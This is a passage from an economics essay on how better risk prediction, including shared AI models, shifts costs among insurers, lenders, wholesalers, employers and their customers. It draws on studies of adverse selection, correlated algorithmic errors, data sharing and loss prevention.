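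Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu (2025) find in *Markets for Models* that a lone seller of a prediction model captures its whole benefit to the buyer, while competing sellers each earn only what their model adds to the others. An early seller may therefore choose a more biased model than the buyer would want, because that can discourage a second seller from entering. The buyer in their analysis has no rivals, so it leaves out what insurers would pay for fear of falling behind. Including that would presumably make an early seller's position even more valuable.

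Private data have the opposite effect, because no insurer can read another's driving recordings or claim files. A large insurer with decades of adjusters' notes can give a language model more to read than a small one can, so the gap between them may widen even if both buy the same model. Wildfire and flood risk depend on terrain, vegetation and buildings, which anyone can photograph from above, so insurers' knowledge of these hazards should converge. The best evidence of a person's driving habits is in records that one company holds, so the gap between insurers is likely to last longer for driving risk.

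### The same model, the same mistakes

If insurers converge on a few models, they will also share those models' errors. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) examines two firms that sell the same product and use algorithms to decide who gets a discount. Suppose each algorithm judges 80% of customers correctly. A customer who cannot afford the full price needs at least one firm to offer the discount. Both firms wrongly withhold it 4% of the time if their algorithms make independent mistakes, and 20% of the time if they use the same algorithm.

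Customers who would pay the full price lose as well, because they are less likely to receive a discount by mistake. When the two firms' algorithms are independent, 36% of these customers get at least one discounted offer, compared with 20% when the algorithms are identical. Jo and colleagues prove that customers in their model are always worse off when the firms' errors are more alike. The firms may be better off. If the full price earns twice as much as the discounted one and three-quarters of customers would pay it, both firms profit from similar errors as long as fewer than a third of those customers would accept the more expensive of two different offers. In some cases a firm will choose a less accurate algorithm to match its competitor's. Jo and colleagues suggest that American courts could treat such a choice as a sign of collusion.

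These algorithms predict what customers are willing to pay, not what their claims will cost. American insurance regulators generally do not let insurers price on willingness to pay, and Jin and Vasserman count 15 states that ban the practice outright. Similar models of expected loss affect prices in a way that Jo and colleagues' result does not capture. Two insurers with the same model have the same information, so neither needs to add a margin for the winner's curse, and average prices should fall.

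When insurers make the same mistakes, the harm is concentrated on particular people. Suppose five insurers each wrongly refuse one safe house in five. If their errors are independent, all five refuse about one safe house in 3,000. If they use the same model, all five refuse the same one in five, and the owners have to use the residual market.

If a shared model instead underrated the fire risk of a whole district, every insurer using it there would charge too little, and a single fire could exhaust the reserves of several of them at once. Blier-Wong warns that reusing the same models makes insurers dependent on shared predictions and on the companies that supply them.

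### Who pays if the gap stays wide, and who pays if it closes

These effects lead to two forecasts about residual risk, depending on how evenly insurers adopt better prediction. The table uses the wildfire example to give rough prices under each forecast for two owners, one with a very safe house and the other with one of the most dangerous in the group.

| | No insurer has the risk model | One insurer has it | Every insurer has it |
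|---|---|---|---|
| House with an expected loss of $100 | $500 | $879 | close to $100 |
| House with an expected loss of $990 | $500 | $929 | close to $990 |
| Average price | $500 | $888 | close to $500 |

If the gap stays wide, the most dangerous houses remain with the less informed insurers. When those insurers leave, the cost passes to residual markets, which pass it on to other insurers' customers or taxpayers.

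If the information gap between insurers closes, no insurer is left with risks that others have avoided. High-risk people carry those risks themselves, either by paying their full expected loss or by going without cover. The owner of the dangerous house pays about $490 more than when no insurer could tell the houses apart, but only about $60 more than when a single insurer could. Most of the harm to high-risk customers therefore comes when the first insurer gains the information. Closing the gap helps low-risk owners, because it ends the markup that the lone informed insurer could charge them.

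The two outcomes may alternate. A new source of data gives an insurer a lead, rivals catch up over several years, as they did with driving monitors, and then another source creates a new lead. Pretrained models could shorten this cycle, ending each insurer's lead sooner and making customers with high expected losses face their full cost earlier.

### Should insurers have to share what they know?

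One way to close the gap deliberately is to give every insurer access to the better predictions. Two well-constructed studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether this is wise.

*How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change* considers a version of the wildfire model in which the uninformed insurers can tell whether a house's expected loss is above or below the group's average. In the worked example, they would charge about $429 for the safer half of houses and $929 for the riskier half. The informed insurer would have to undercut the lower price to win safe houses, so the owner of a house with an expected loss of $100 would pay $379 instead of $879. The average price across all owners would fall from $888 to about $646, or to about $538 if the houses were sorted into four equal classes. Even crude information therefore removes most of the markup when it is widely shared.

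Sharing would also keep insurers in the market under the $800 price cap that drove out the uninformed ones in the earlier example. With the two classes, the average price would be about $679, which is below the cap, so everyone could buy cover.

The weakness of this result is that the paper does not model the cost of producing the information. The informed insurer's profit drops from $388 per house to $146 when its rivals get the two classes. If the risk model cost $200 a year per house, no insurer would buy it under a sharing rule, so there would be no information to share.

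Jin and Vasserman examine this problem for driving monitors. Drivers dislike the monitors, and the average driver would need to gain about $93 to accept one. The insurer therefore offers a discount at the start and earns the money back later from good drivers whom its rivals cannot recognise. If the law made it share the results, rivals could offer those drivers better terms as soon as the monitoring ended. The simulation compares three cases, with money in dollars per driver per year.

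| | Prices the insurer actually charged | Prices that would maximise its profit | Forced sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting discount for accepting a monitor | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of all drivers monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring insurer's profit | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Change in consumers' welfare | – | +$4.70 | +$2.20 |
| Change in total benefit | – | +$8.40 | +$2.90 |

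Jin and Vasserman conclude that forced data sharing would reduce the amount of data collected and leave consumers worse off. That conclusion compares forced sharing with profit-maximising prices, which the insurer was not charging. Compared with the prices it did charge, forced sharing raises the share of drivers monitored, consumers' welfare and even the insurer's own profit. The gain comes from the insurer setting better prices, which it could have done without a sharing rule, so the fair comparison depends on why it had not. Jin and Vasserman mention pressure from regulators and limits within the company. If those constraints would persist, sharing does not clearly reduce data collection, though it might by making the insurer even less willing to invest. The simulation also assumes that rivals never start their own monitoring programmes, although several large ones did.

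Apart from that point about benchmarks, the two studies differ mainly in whether the information would exist anyway. A fire map draws on terrain and satellite images and doesn't require homeowners' consent. A vendor can sell it to many insurers, or a state can pay for it once and publish it. A record of someone's driving exists only if an insurer pays that person to produce it. Sharing information about natural hazards should therefore do more good and less harm than sharing information about behaviour.

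Jin and Vasserman suggest something like a patent, with a short period of exclusive use before the insurer has to share its information. Suppose a risk model costs $1,000 per house in the group to build and stays useful for five years. If the insurer can keep the model private, it earns $388 a year, or $1,940 in total, so it builds the model. If it has to share the two classes immediately, it earns $146 a year, or $730 in total, and doesn't build it. With two years of exclusive use followed by three of sharing, it earns $1,214, so it still builds the model, and customers get the lower prices for the last three years. The right period depends on what the information costs to produce, which insurers know but regulators mostly don't.

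Even a rule that reduces data collection may do no harm. If the data only sort customers, then by Hirshleifer's reasoning society loses nothing when firms collect less data, and it saves the cost of collection. Jin and Vasserman count less monitoring as a loss largely because monitored drivers have fewer accidents, so the case for protecting an insurer's incentive to collect data depends on whether the data prevent losses. A state could require insurers to share monitoring results after a fixed delay, then compare its monitoring and crash rates with those of neighbouring states that have no such rule. This would test whether the rule reduces monitoring and whether less monitoring leads to more crashes.

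## Credit, share trading and hiring: does the same pattern appear?

A house is as likely to burn whichever company insures it, and an owner whom one insurer refuses can still apply to another with a cruder fire map, or in the end to a residual market. For better prediction to push worse risks onto other firms in another line of business, four conditions should hold:

- A customer costs, or is worth, about the same to any firm.
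- People whom one firm refuses can go to a less informed firm.
- The less informed firm does not know about the refusal.
- Someone stands last in line and takes whoever remains.

If customers are worth different amounts to different firms, one firm's refusal is weak evidence for the others. If firms can see each other's refusals, the less informed firm can refuse too, and the customer keeps the risk.

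### Refused borrowers and the next bank

Someone who is about to lose their job will miss payments to any bank, so a borrower costs every lender roughly the same. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) analyses banks that each test applicants independently and make mistakes. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average creditworthiness of borrowers falls.

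Suppose 1,000 people want a loan, 800 of them good borrowers and 200 bad, and every bank's test correctly identifies 80% of each group. A lone bank lends to 640 good borrowers and 40 bad ones. It refuses 160 of each, so if those people apply to a second bank, half of them are bad borrowers. The table assumes that people keep applying until a bank accepts them or every bank has refused them.

| Banks in the market | Good borrowers who get a loan | Bad borrowers who get a loan | Bad borrowers as a share of loans |
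|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 40 | 6% |
| 2 | 768 | 72 | 9% |
| 5 | 800 | 134 | 14% |
| 20 | 800 | 198 | 20% |

Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, uses a model of this kind and points out that the effect depends on banks making separate mistakes. If all banks use the same credit score, a second application gets the same answer as the first. Twenty banks with separate tests that are each right 90% of the time would have the same loan-loss rate as twenty banks sharing one test that is right only 53% of the time.

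That comparison makes the shared test look better than it is, because banks care about profit and a poor test also turns away good customers. In one of Shaffer's examples, a fifth of applicants are bad and repay only half of what they borrow, and the shared test needs to be right only 53.5% of the time to match the profit from the separate tests. In another, a tenth are bad and repay 80%, and the shared test has to be right 89.7% of the time. Borrowers also have reason to dislike the shared test, because the 160 good borrowers who fail it in the table's market cannot get a loan anywhere, just as owners of safe houses cannot get insurance when every insurer uses the same model and refuses them.

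Shaffer looked for the effect in the records of American commercial banks from 1986 to 1995. A new bank should attract a backlog of people whom older banks have already refused. In their first year, new banks wrote off less than mature banks did, probably because loans take time to go bad. From the third year to the sixth, they wrote off about twice as much as mature banks, and their losses did not fall to the mature banks' level until the tenth year.

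New banks may also lend carelessly because they are inexperienced or in a hurry to grow. Shaffer responds to the first explanation by noting that regulators require new banks to have experienced managers, but has no answer to the second. A separate comparison of 2,864 mature banks in 1990 avoids the problem of age. In a city with five banks, having a sixth was associated with write-offs higher by about 0.027% of loans, against an average of around 1%. The link appeared in business loans but not consumer loans. That fits the argument about shared tests, since consumer lenders already used the same few credit bureaus, which keep records of people's borrowing. But the consumer figures are weak evidence, because credit card lenders compete nationally and the data left out savings and loan associations, which also lend to consumers.

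*The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market* (Carmichael, 2017) has better evidence because it uses data from two rival lenders, Lending Club and Prosper. They were then the largest American peer-to-peer lenders, which arrange loans online from many small investors. Among borrowers who received the same contract, those the competitor had rejected were twice as likely to default. Default was also more likely when the competitor had offered a higher interest rate or a smaller loan. Researchers seldom get such records from two rival insurers.

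Lenders can't easily protect themselves by finding out which applicants other lenders have refused, because refusals are mostly hidden. American credit reports list a person's recent applications but not their outcomes. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) reports that credit scores in the United States and Britain mask recent applications. A lender therefore has to assume that some of its applicants have been refused elsewhere.

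The same paper proves that giving every lender better information can make the whole market less efficient. A lender that receives a favourable new signal about a doubtful applicant may approve a loan that several others have turned down for good reason. The paper uses this result to defend a European Central Bank guideline under which banks should be stricter about overruling a bad score than a good one. It also cites the collapse of the British bank HBOS, which regulators blamed partly on its taking customers whom better established banks had refused.

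### A lender near the end of the line

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, measure what a lender gains by choosing better whom to refuse, whereas Carmichael's comparison measures what a refusal reveals about a borrower. They studied an American company that sells used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Before June 2001, its staff interviewed applicants and asked everyone for a down payment of at least $600. The company then began scoring applicants from their credit records, letting safer applicants borrow for newer cars and requiring the riskiest to put down as much as $1,500.

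Profit rose by about $1,000 a loan, on loans averaging about $9,000. On high-risk loans the gain was about $1,200 and came mainly from better repayment, since fewer high-risk applicants bought a car and those who did defaulted less. On low-risk loans the gain was similar but came from lending more. Interest rates hardly varied with the score, because most were already at or near the legal limit. The company didn't change its marketing, and the mix of applicants stayed the same, though their number fell by 12%, perhaps because the economy slowed. So the gain seems to have come from treating its own applicants differently, much as Progressive gained more from its own monitored drivers than from drivers it took from rivals.

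The study follows only one company, so it cannot show whether people who could not raise the down payment found another lender. The company was already close to a last resort. Its average applicant had about nine recent credit inquiries. About 35% of its loans defaulted within a year, fewer than 40% were repaid in full, and borrowers paid interest of nearly 30% a year. A borrower wrongly turned away by cheaper lenders pays that rate too, and is in the same position as the owner of a safe house who can only get cover from an insurer with a crude fire map.

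*The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, the published version of the study, also reports that profits became more similar across the company's dealerships after it adopted scoring, apparently because the score replaced the judgment of local staff, whose skill varied. If the same holds between firms, buying a score would help weaker lenders most.

### Open banking and online lenders

Some governments have tried to close the information gap between lenders. Under open banking, a customer can tell their bank to share their account records with another company, such as an online lender. By October 2021, about 80 countries had government-led schemes of this sort.

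*Open banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) models a bank competing with an online lender. The bank has the customer's records, and the online lender has better software but little data. Each tests the applicant and decides whether to make an offer. The lender with the weaker test suffers the winner's curse and sometimes makes no offer even to people who pass.

A simplified version shows the effect sharing can have. Of every 100 applicants, 90 are good borrowers who always pass both tests and repay in full, and ten are bad borrowers who repay nothing. No applicant will pay more than 36% interest, and lenders' only costs are bad loans. The bank's test catches 60% of bad borrowers throughout.

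| | No sharing | Sharing makes the online lender slightly better than the bank | Sharing makes it far better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad borrowers the online lender's test catches | 55% | 65% | 95% |
| Average interest rate for good borrowers | 7.7% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| Bad borrowers who get a loan | 65% | 59% | 39% |
| Better-informed lender's profit per $1,000 applied for | $5 | $5 | $35 |

A small improvement in the online lender's screening lowers the rate that good borrowers pay, because fewer bad loans need covering and the two lenders still compete closely. A large improvement raises the rate, even though bad loans fall much further. The customers the bank wins are then more likely to be ones the online lender turned down, so the bank competes less and the online lender can charge more. Zhiguo He and colleagues find that all borrowers can end up worse off even when sharing is voluntary,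 since lenders treat anyone who keeps their records private as a likely bad risk. This harm disappears if several online lenders are about equally good, just as a second informed insurer brought prices down in the wildfire example.

The limited evidence from lenders' own records is more encouraging. Nam's *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* found that applicants with lower credit scores at a large German online lender were more willing to share their bank records. Sharing made approval more likely and lowered interest rates, and those who shared defaulted less. These findings are compatible because applicants with poor scores but healthy accounts have the most to gain from sharing. Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng's *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments* (2026) similarly found that small businesses that took more of their payments electronically got more loans approved by an Indian online lender,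 got cheaper loans and defaulted less, even after allowing for their credit scores. In the United States, the Philadelphia Fed's *Fintech Innovations in Banking* (2025) found that banks working with financial technology firms offered better terms to some borrowers with weak credit records, while defaults among such borrowers fell on average.

These studies show lenders finding good borrowers whom the usual scores miss, but not what happened to the other lenders or to applicants with unhealthy accounts. The Philadelphia Fed reports that the banks kept charging risky borrowers a large premium, so better information did little to help those borrowers.

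Better-equipped lenders do not always get the better customers either. Di Maggio and Yao (2020), in *Fintech Borrowers*, found that American online lenders won market share by lending first to higher-risk people and later to safer ones, and that their borrowers defaulted more often than comparable neighbours. Even with good software, a new lender may have to start with people whom others have refused, as Shaffer's new banks did. Vives (2025), in *FinTech Competition in Lending*, calls the evidence on loan prices, defaults and data sharing mixed.

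Applying to several lenders has become easy. Günsberg and Kuhnen (2026), in *Learning How To Borrow in a Fintech World*, examined 730,000 applications by 200,000 people in online loan marketplaces and found that the same applicant received widely differing offers. Borrowers benefit from comparing these offers, but the lender whose offer wins is exposed to the winner's curse.

### Mortgages on homes that may flood

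In the United States, a lender that knows a loan is risky can often sell it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy mortgages up to a size limit and guarantee investors against default. The fee they charge does not depend on flood risk. A lender with good flood maps could therefore keep the mortgages on homes at low risk of flooding and sell the riskier ones, as American crop insurers pass their worst policies to the government.

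Ouazad and Kahn (2022), in *Mortgage Finance and Climate Change*, reported a similar pattern among mortgage lenders after natural disasters. They compared mortgages just below the size limit for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with mortgages just above it. After 15 disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage, lenders appeared to approve and sell more of the eligible loans relative to the larger ones.

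The journal retracted the article in 2025. LaCour-Little, Pavlov and Wachter (2022), in *Adverse Selection and Climate Risk*, had found two errors in its data, and correcting either one reversed the result. The first error was giving every expensive county the same limit, so Collier County in Florida had a limit of $625,500 for 2012 instead of $448,500. The second came from rounding. The standard limit in 2005 was $359,650, but the loan records round to the nearest thousand, so a loan at the limit appeared as $360,000 and counted as too large to sell. Loans at the limit were counted correctly in 2006, when it was a round $417,000, so loans below the limit seemed to jump right after a year with five hurricanes.

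Fannie Mae paid for the critique and employed one of its three authors, and it has an interest in showing that lenders are not sending it bad loans. Ouazad and Kahn (2023), in *Mortgage Securitization Dynamics in the Aftermath of Natural Disasters*, replied that the critics had assigned many loans to the wrong hurricane year, including about a third of those for Hurricane Frances in 2004. But mistakes in the critics' separately built data set would not explain why they also reversed the result using Ouazad and Kahn's own data and code. The journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) before the retraction, and Ouazad and Kahn are revising the paper, according to a notice on the working paper. The original finding should not be used as evidence for now. The retraction is not evidence that lenders never pass on bad loans, and LaCour-Little and colleagues say that their results do not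 call the method into question.

*Do Mortgage Lenders Respond to Flood Risk?* (Blickle, Perry and Santos, 2024), a larger study, reports a more modest result. It matched 13.7 million mortgage applications from 2018 to 2021 with a commercial estimate of each home's flood risk, and examined homes outside the official flood zones, where the law does not require flood insurance. With the fullest set of controls, large banks were 0.58 percentage points less likely to lend on a home with substantial unmapped risk than on a similar home without it. For nonbank lenders the gap was only 0.13 points, and they were slightly more likely to sell their loans on such homes.

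Those differences are too small to have moved much risk. Public agencies ended up with 52% of the value of eligible mortgages on homes with unmapped flood risk, the same share as on homes with little or no flood risk. They hold a lot of flood risk mainly because they buy about half of eligible mortgages at a price that doesn't reflect it. Lenders selecting riskier loans to sell to them adds only slightly to that risk.

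The balance could shift as non-banks make more of the loans. They sell 93% of the value of their mortgages on the exposed homes, compared with 63% for banks, and their share of all American mortgage lending rose from 47.8% in 2012 to 61.6% in 2023. Blickle and colleagues think large banks' caution about flooding contributed to that rise, although it is usually attributed to lighter regulation and newer technology.

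Homeowners lose money before any lender or agency does. Only about 1% of single-family homes outside the official flood zones have flood insurance. Inside the zones, Florida lenders pass the risk to the public flood insurance programme and, through higher down payments, to households without enough cover, according to *Who Bears Flood Risk?* (Sastry, 2026). The public programme pays at most $250,000 for damage to a house. Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and has a $320,000 mortgage. A total loss would leave $70,000 of the loan uncovered. If the lender instead required a larger down payment and lent only $250,000, the insurance would cover the whole loan and the owner would bear the remaining $150,000 of the rebuilding cost.

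### Small investors' orders and everyone else's

Share trading has the clearest common value of the three sectors, because a share that is about to fall will lose the same amount for any dealer who buys it. Dealers make money by selling for slightly more than they pay, and lose it when the person on the other side of the trade knows something they do not.

American brokers send many small investors' orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill the orders themselves and often pay the broker for them. Wholesalers want these orders because small investors seldom know that a price is about to move. Knowing which broker sent an order is enough for a wholesaler to judge it probably safe to fill, so it does not have to predict anything about the individual investor.

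Suppose a share will be worth either $99 or $101, and an exchange receives 100 orders, 20 from traders who know which and 80 from people who don't. A dealer who sells at $100.20 and buys at $99.80 breaks even, earning 20 cents a share on the uninformed orders and losing 80 cents a share on the informed ones. If wholesalers take 50 of the 80 uninformed orders, exchange dealers have only 30 left to cover their losses on the same 20 informed ones, so they have to charge 40 cents a share. A wholesaler can then offer small investors a price 10 cents better than the exchange's and still charge them 10 cents more than they paid before. The large insurer in the wildfire example did the same to the owners of safe houses.

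*Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?* (Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara, 1996) tested whether this sorting happens. It compared trades in the same shares on the New York Stock Exchange and on the Cincinnati Stock Exchange, where dealers filled orders they had bought from brokers. Informed traders can't be identified directly, but on days with private news they all buy or all sell, so an unusual excess of buying or selling reveals their presence. New York's orders carried significantly more information than Cincinnati's, as cream-skimming would predict.

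It is less clear whether other investors paid for this. *Third Market Broker-Dealers* (Battalio, 1997) examined what happened when one large buyer of orders, Madoff's trading firm, started to deal in shares listed in New York. The gap between buying and selling prices did not widen, and if anything it narrowed. Competition from the new dealer may have outweighed the damage from sorting, or the sorting may have been too mild to matter. In the example, 50 of the 80 uninformed orders leave at once, a much bigger loss than one new dealer would cause.

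In *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber, Huang and colleagues placed about 85,000 orders, sending identical ones through six accounts at the same time. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% across the accounts, and wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. Payments to brokers did not explain the gap. Wholesalers may be treating each broker's customers as a risk class, though the experiment could not establish that.

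American and European regulators have taken different approaches. In December 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that many small investors' orders should go to an auction before a wholesaler could fill them, which would have let exchange traders bid for the harmless orders. It estimated that investors were losing about $1.5 billion a year because such competition was missing, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The European Union banned payments to brokers for orders, and the last national exemptions ended on June 30, 2026. The ban removes one reason for sending orders to wholesalers but does not stop brokers from keeping small investors' orders apart from the rest.

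The exchange is the last resort in share trading, in that anyone may trade at its posted prices. Any extra cost falls on the investors who trade there, including pension funds that know no more than small investors but trade in quantities wholesalers do not want.

### Workers whom every employer refuses

In hiring, the first condition to fail is common value, the assumption that an applicant is worth the same to every employer. A careful but slow programmer may be a poor hire for a start-up but a good one for a company that makes pacemakers. If value depended entirely on the match, an employer would learn nothing from another's refusal, and better prediction would help both employers and applicants by steering people to jobs that suit them.

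Part of a worker's value carries over from one job to the next, and employers act accordingly. *Layoffs and Lemons* (Gibbons and Katz, 1991) compared Americans who had been laid off with those who lost their jobs because a plant closed. A firm chooses whom to lay off, but everyone loses their job when a plant closes, so only a layoff reflects the firm's judgment of the worker. The laid-off workers took longer to find new jobs and earned less in them than the workers from closed plants.

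Employers can also see signs of earlier refusals. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent about 12,000 invented applications for some 3,000 real jobs and randomly varied how long the applicant had been out of work. Invitations to interview fell sharply over the first eight months of unemployment. A less informed employer can treat a long gap on a CV as a warning, so it is less likely than a new bank to end up with the people its rivals turned down. The loss falls on applicants, including those whose earlier refusals were bad luck.

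Shared screening software could close off a rejected applicant's remaining chances with other employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers who adopt the same algorithm can make worse hires as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgment.

Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three candidates, one of whom is excellent while the other two add nothing. Either firm is equally likely to choose first. An algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 70% of the time, second 10% and last 20%. For a human recruiter, the figures are 55%, 30% and 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate 80% of the time, because the second firm chooses from the same ranking. If each uses its own recruiter, the chance is 86.5%, because the second recruiter often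 catches the first one's mistake. Yet each firm is more likely to hire the excellent candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Its chance rises from 43% to 52% if the other firm uses a recruiter, and from 38% to 40% if the other firm uses the algorithm.

A shared credit score protects banks from the winner's curse, because people refused by one bank are also refused by the next. In hiring, a mistaken rejection is often corrected when another employer hires the applicant, and a shared test can prevent that.

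Two studies have measured how often different AI systems make the same mistakes. Toups, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech. In every setting, some users got a wrong result from all the available systems, and improving individual systems rarely reduced the number of such users. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

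An employer that buys its screening from a different supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects. The first study did not cover hiring. The second found results consistent with the theory in a simulated job market, but did not count real applicants whom every employer rejected. Counting them would require tracing applications across employers, which software suppliers that serve many employers are best placed to do.

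Most countries have no residual market for workers. Not everyone qualifies for unemployment benefits, and the benefits run out, so workers and their families bear the rest of the cost. An employer that overlooks a good applicant loses something too, but it can usually hire someone else.

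## Does better prediction lead to more prevention?

In most of the examples so far, better prediction changes who pays for losses without changing the losses themselves. If it also led people to crash less or build safer houses, it would be worth having even when firms bought it only to take customers from one another. But an insurer that can use a forecast to reward careful customers can also use it to refuse risky ones, which is often cheaper.

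### Drivers who know they are being scored

The best evidence that prediction can reduce losses comes from Jin and Vasserman's study of driving monitors, which covered about a million customers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could agree to use a monitoring device for 100 to 150 days. The device could beep at bad driving, and drivers could check their results online. At the first renewal, the insurer gave monitored drivers an extra discount that depended on their score and averaged about 7%. The discount continued in later years without further monitoring.

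Jin and Vasserman measured how monitored drivers' claims changed after the device was removed and subtracted the change among other drivers over the same months. Claims were 23% lower during the monitoring period. The device recorded for only 142 days on average, so they estimate that drivers monitored for the full six months would have made about 30% fewer claims.

The volunteers were also safer to begin with. In the first six months, they made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers than comparable customers who declined the device. More careful driving explains 64% of this gap, and the rest exists because safer drivers were more willing to be monitored. Among the volunteers, a driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the next period.

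Claims rose again after the device was removed, and a test using drivers' past speeding records found no evidence that monitoring had taught them better habits. This fits the insurer's incentives, since a good score lowered the premium for years, but careful driving after monitoring ended earned nothing extra unless it avoided a claim. Continuous monitoring might prevent more crashes. Making it compulsory would probably prevent fewer per driver than keeping it voluntary, because the volunteers may have been those who found it easiest to drive better.

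Even so, most of the programme's value came from safer driving. Drivers in the market gained an average of $11.60 a year each. When Jin and Vasserman repeated the simulation with no change in anyone's driving, the net gain to drivers and insurers together fell by 64%, from $13.30 to $4.80, and the industry's combined profits went down. The calculation assumes that the insurer did not raise prices for customers who declined the device, as was the case in practice.

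Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, studied the daily driving records of monitored customers at a large American insurer. Hard braking fell 21% over six months, but mileage did not change. Drivers improved more in states where the type of insurance system raises premiums, which suggests they were responding to money as well as to the feedback. The study has no driving records for people without the device, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of claims.

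### Making houses harder to burn

A driving monitor measures something the driver can change within a day, whereas State Farm's wildfire classes, which divide California into kilometre squares, measure where a house stands. A finer map may discourage people from building on a dangerous hillside, but it gives the owner of an existing house there no reason to replace a wooden roof, because the house would still be in the same square.

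Better roofs and walls do reduce losses. Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, collected records of nearly all American homes in the path of a wildfire between 2000 and 2020 and compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire. A Californian house built in 2008 or later, under the state's strictest wildfire building code, was 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of 40%. Newer houses in places without such codes showed no similar improvement, so the code seems to be the cause. Ludington, Liao and Walls (2025), in *From Risk to Reward*, cite a later version of the estimate, 13 points or 34%.

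Competition did not lead most insurers to reward such work. In 2021 the companies offering discounts for it had about 13% of the state's home insurance market (California Department of Insurance, 2021). Since 2022 the state has required every insurer that prices by wildfire risk to offer a discount, but lets each choose the amount. Ludington and colleagues collected the discount amounts from 25 insurers' filings. Some insurers apply the discount to the whole premium and others only to the part that covers wildfire. The table compares the average discounts with the cost of the work, spread over 25 years at 3% interest.

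| Work on the house | Cost up front | Cost per year | Yearly discount, whole premium | Yearly discount, wildfire part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-resistant roof | $6,300 | $360 | $31 | $8 |
| Gravel strip around the house | $2,782 | $160 | $14 | $5 |
| All measures | about $40,000 | $2,300 | $216 | $102 |

The last row includes discounts for living in a community that organises its own fire protection, but the total discount still covers less than a tenth of the cost. State Farm has precise fire classes but takes only 0.1% off the premium for fire-resistant windows, which is $14 for a customer paying $13,800, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *California Insurers Begin Giving 'Discounts' For Fire-Proofed Homes* (2024).

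Insurers may be keeping some of the savings, but even a perfectly accurate premium would not pay for a full retrofit of the average house. The largest discounts on the wildfire part of the premium average about 17%, or $102, which implies that this part costs around $600 a year. If a full retrofit cut losses by 34%, as building to the code does, a discount that passed on the whole saving would be about $200, still a small fraction of $2,300. Baylis and Boomhower calculate that full retrofits are worth their cost only where the fire hazard is extreme. Accurate discounts could matter more for cheap measures, such as clearing dead plants from under a deck.

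The rules also give insurers a reason to keep discounts small. Many owners qualify without doing anything new. Baylis and Boomhower assume, based on fire inspections, that about a third of owners take such measures voluntarily. An insurer would normally recover the cost of their discounts by raising its base price slightly. California refuses such increases unless the insurer can show which customers will get the discounts, and Ludington and colleagues found only four approvals. Three insurers appear to have responded by dropping wildfire risk from their pricing, which frees them from having to offer the discounts. As a result, more than 500,000 policies carry no discount.

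### The house next door

A burning house can ignite the houses near it, so a fire-resistant house also protects neighbours who did not pay for it. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that a home is about 2.5 percentage points less likely to be destroyed in a wildfire when a house within ten metres meets the building code. The effect disappears at 30 to 40 metres. The published version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), also finds that the codes protect neighbouring homes.

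On their figures, this can stop worthwhile work. Suppose a new house has four close neighbours and a 0.3% chance each year of a serious wildfire. Meeting the code adds $15,660 to the building cost, or about $870 a year over 40 years at 5% interest. Losing the house would cost about $980,000, including its contents, temporary housing and the clean-up. The code would save the owner $570 a year in expected losses and the four neighbours $400 between them. The total benefit of $970 a year exceeds the cost, but the owner's $570 does not, so an owner who counts only their own savings will not build to the code.

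Accurate premiums would not solve this, because a premium based on the owner's own risk rewards only the $570 saved on that house. An insurer covering all five houses would save $970 and could afford to pay for the work. But State Farm, the largest home insurer in California, has about 21% of the market, so on average it would insure fewer than one of the four neighbours and save about $650. When customers are split among many insurers, each insurer has less reason to invest in a neighbourhood.

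Insurers recognise the effect in two ways. Some give a discount for belonging to Firewise USA, a voluntary programme for neighbourhoods. The discount averages $32 to $46 a year, more than for any single measure on the house itself. Insurers also select which houses to cover. Baylis and Boomhower note that one insurer, Allstate Indemnity, would not cover a house in a high-risk area if the house next door had a wood roof. The refused owner cannot replace the neighbour's roof, and the neighbour loses nothing by keeping it.

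A building code avoids the problem by requiring everyone to do the work, but it also forces some people to pay for protection they do not need. In this calculation, the code pays for itself only where the yearly chance of a serious fire is at least 0.45% for homes with no close neighbours, or 0.27% for homes with four. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculation included people's dislike of uninsured losses.

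### Higher premiums and the money for a new roof

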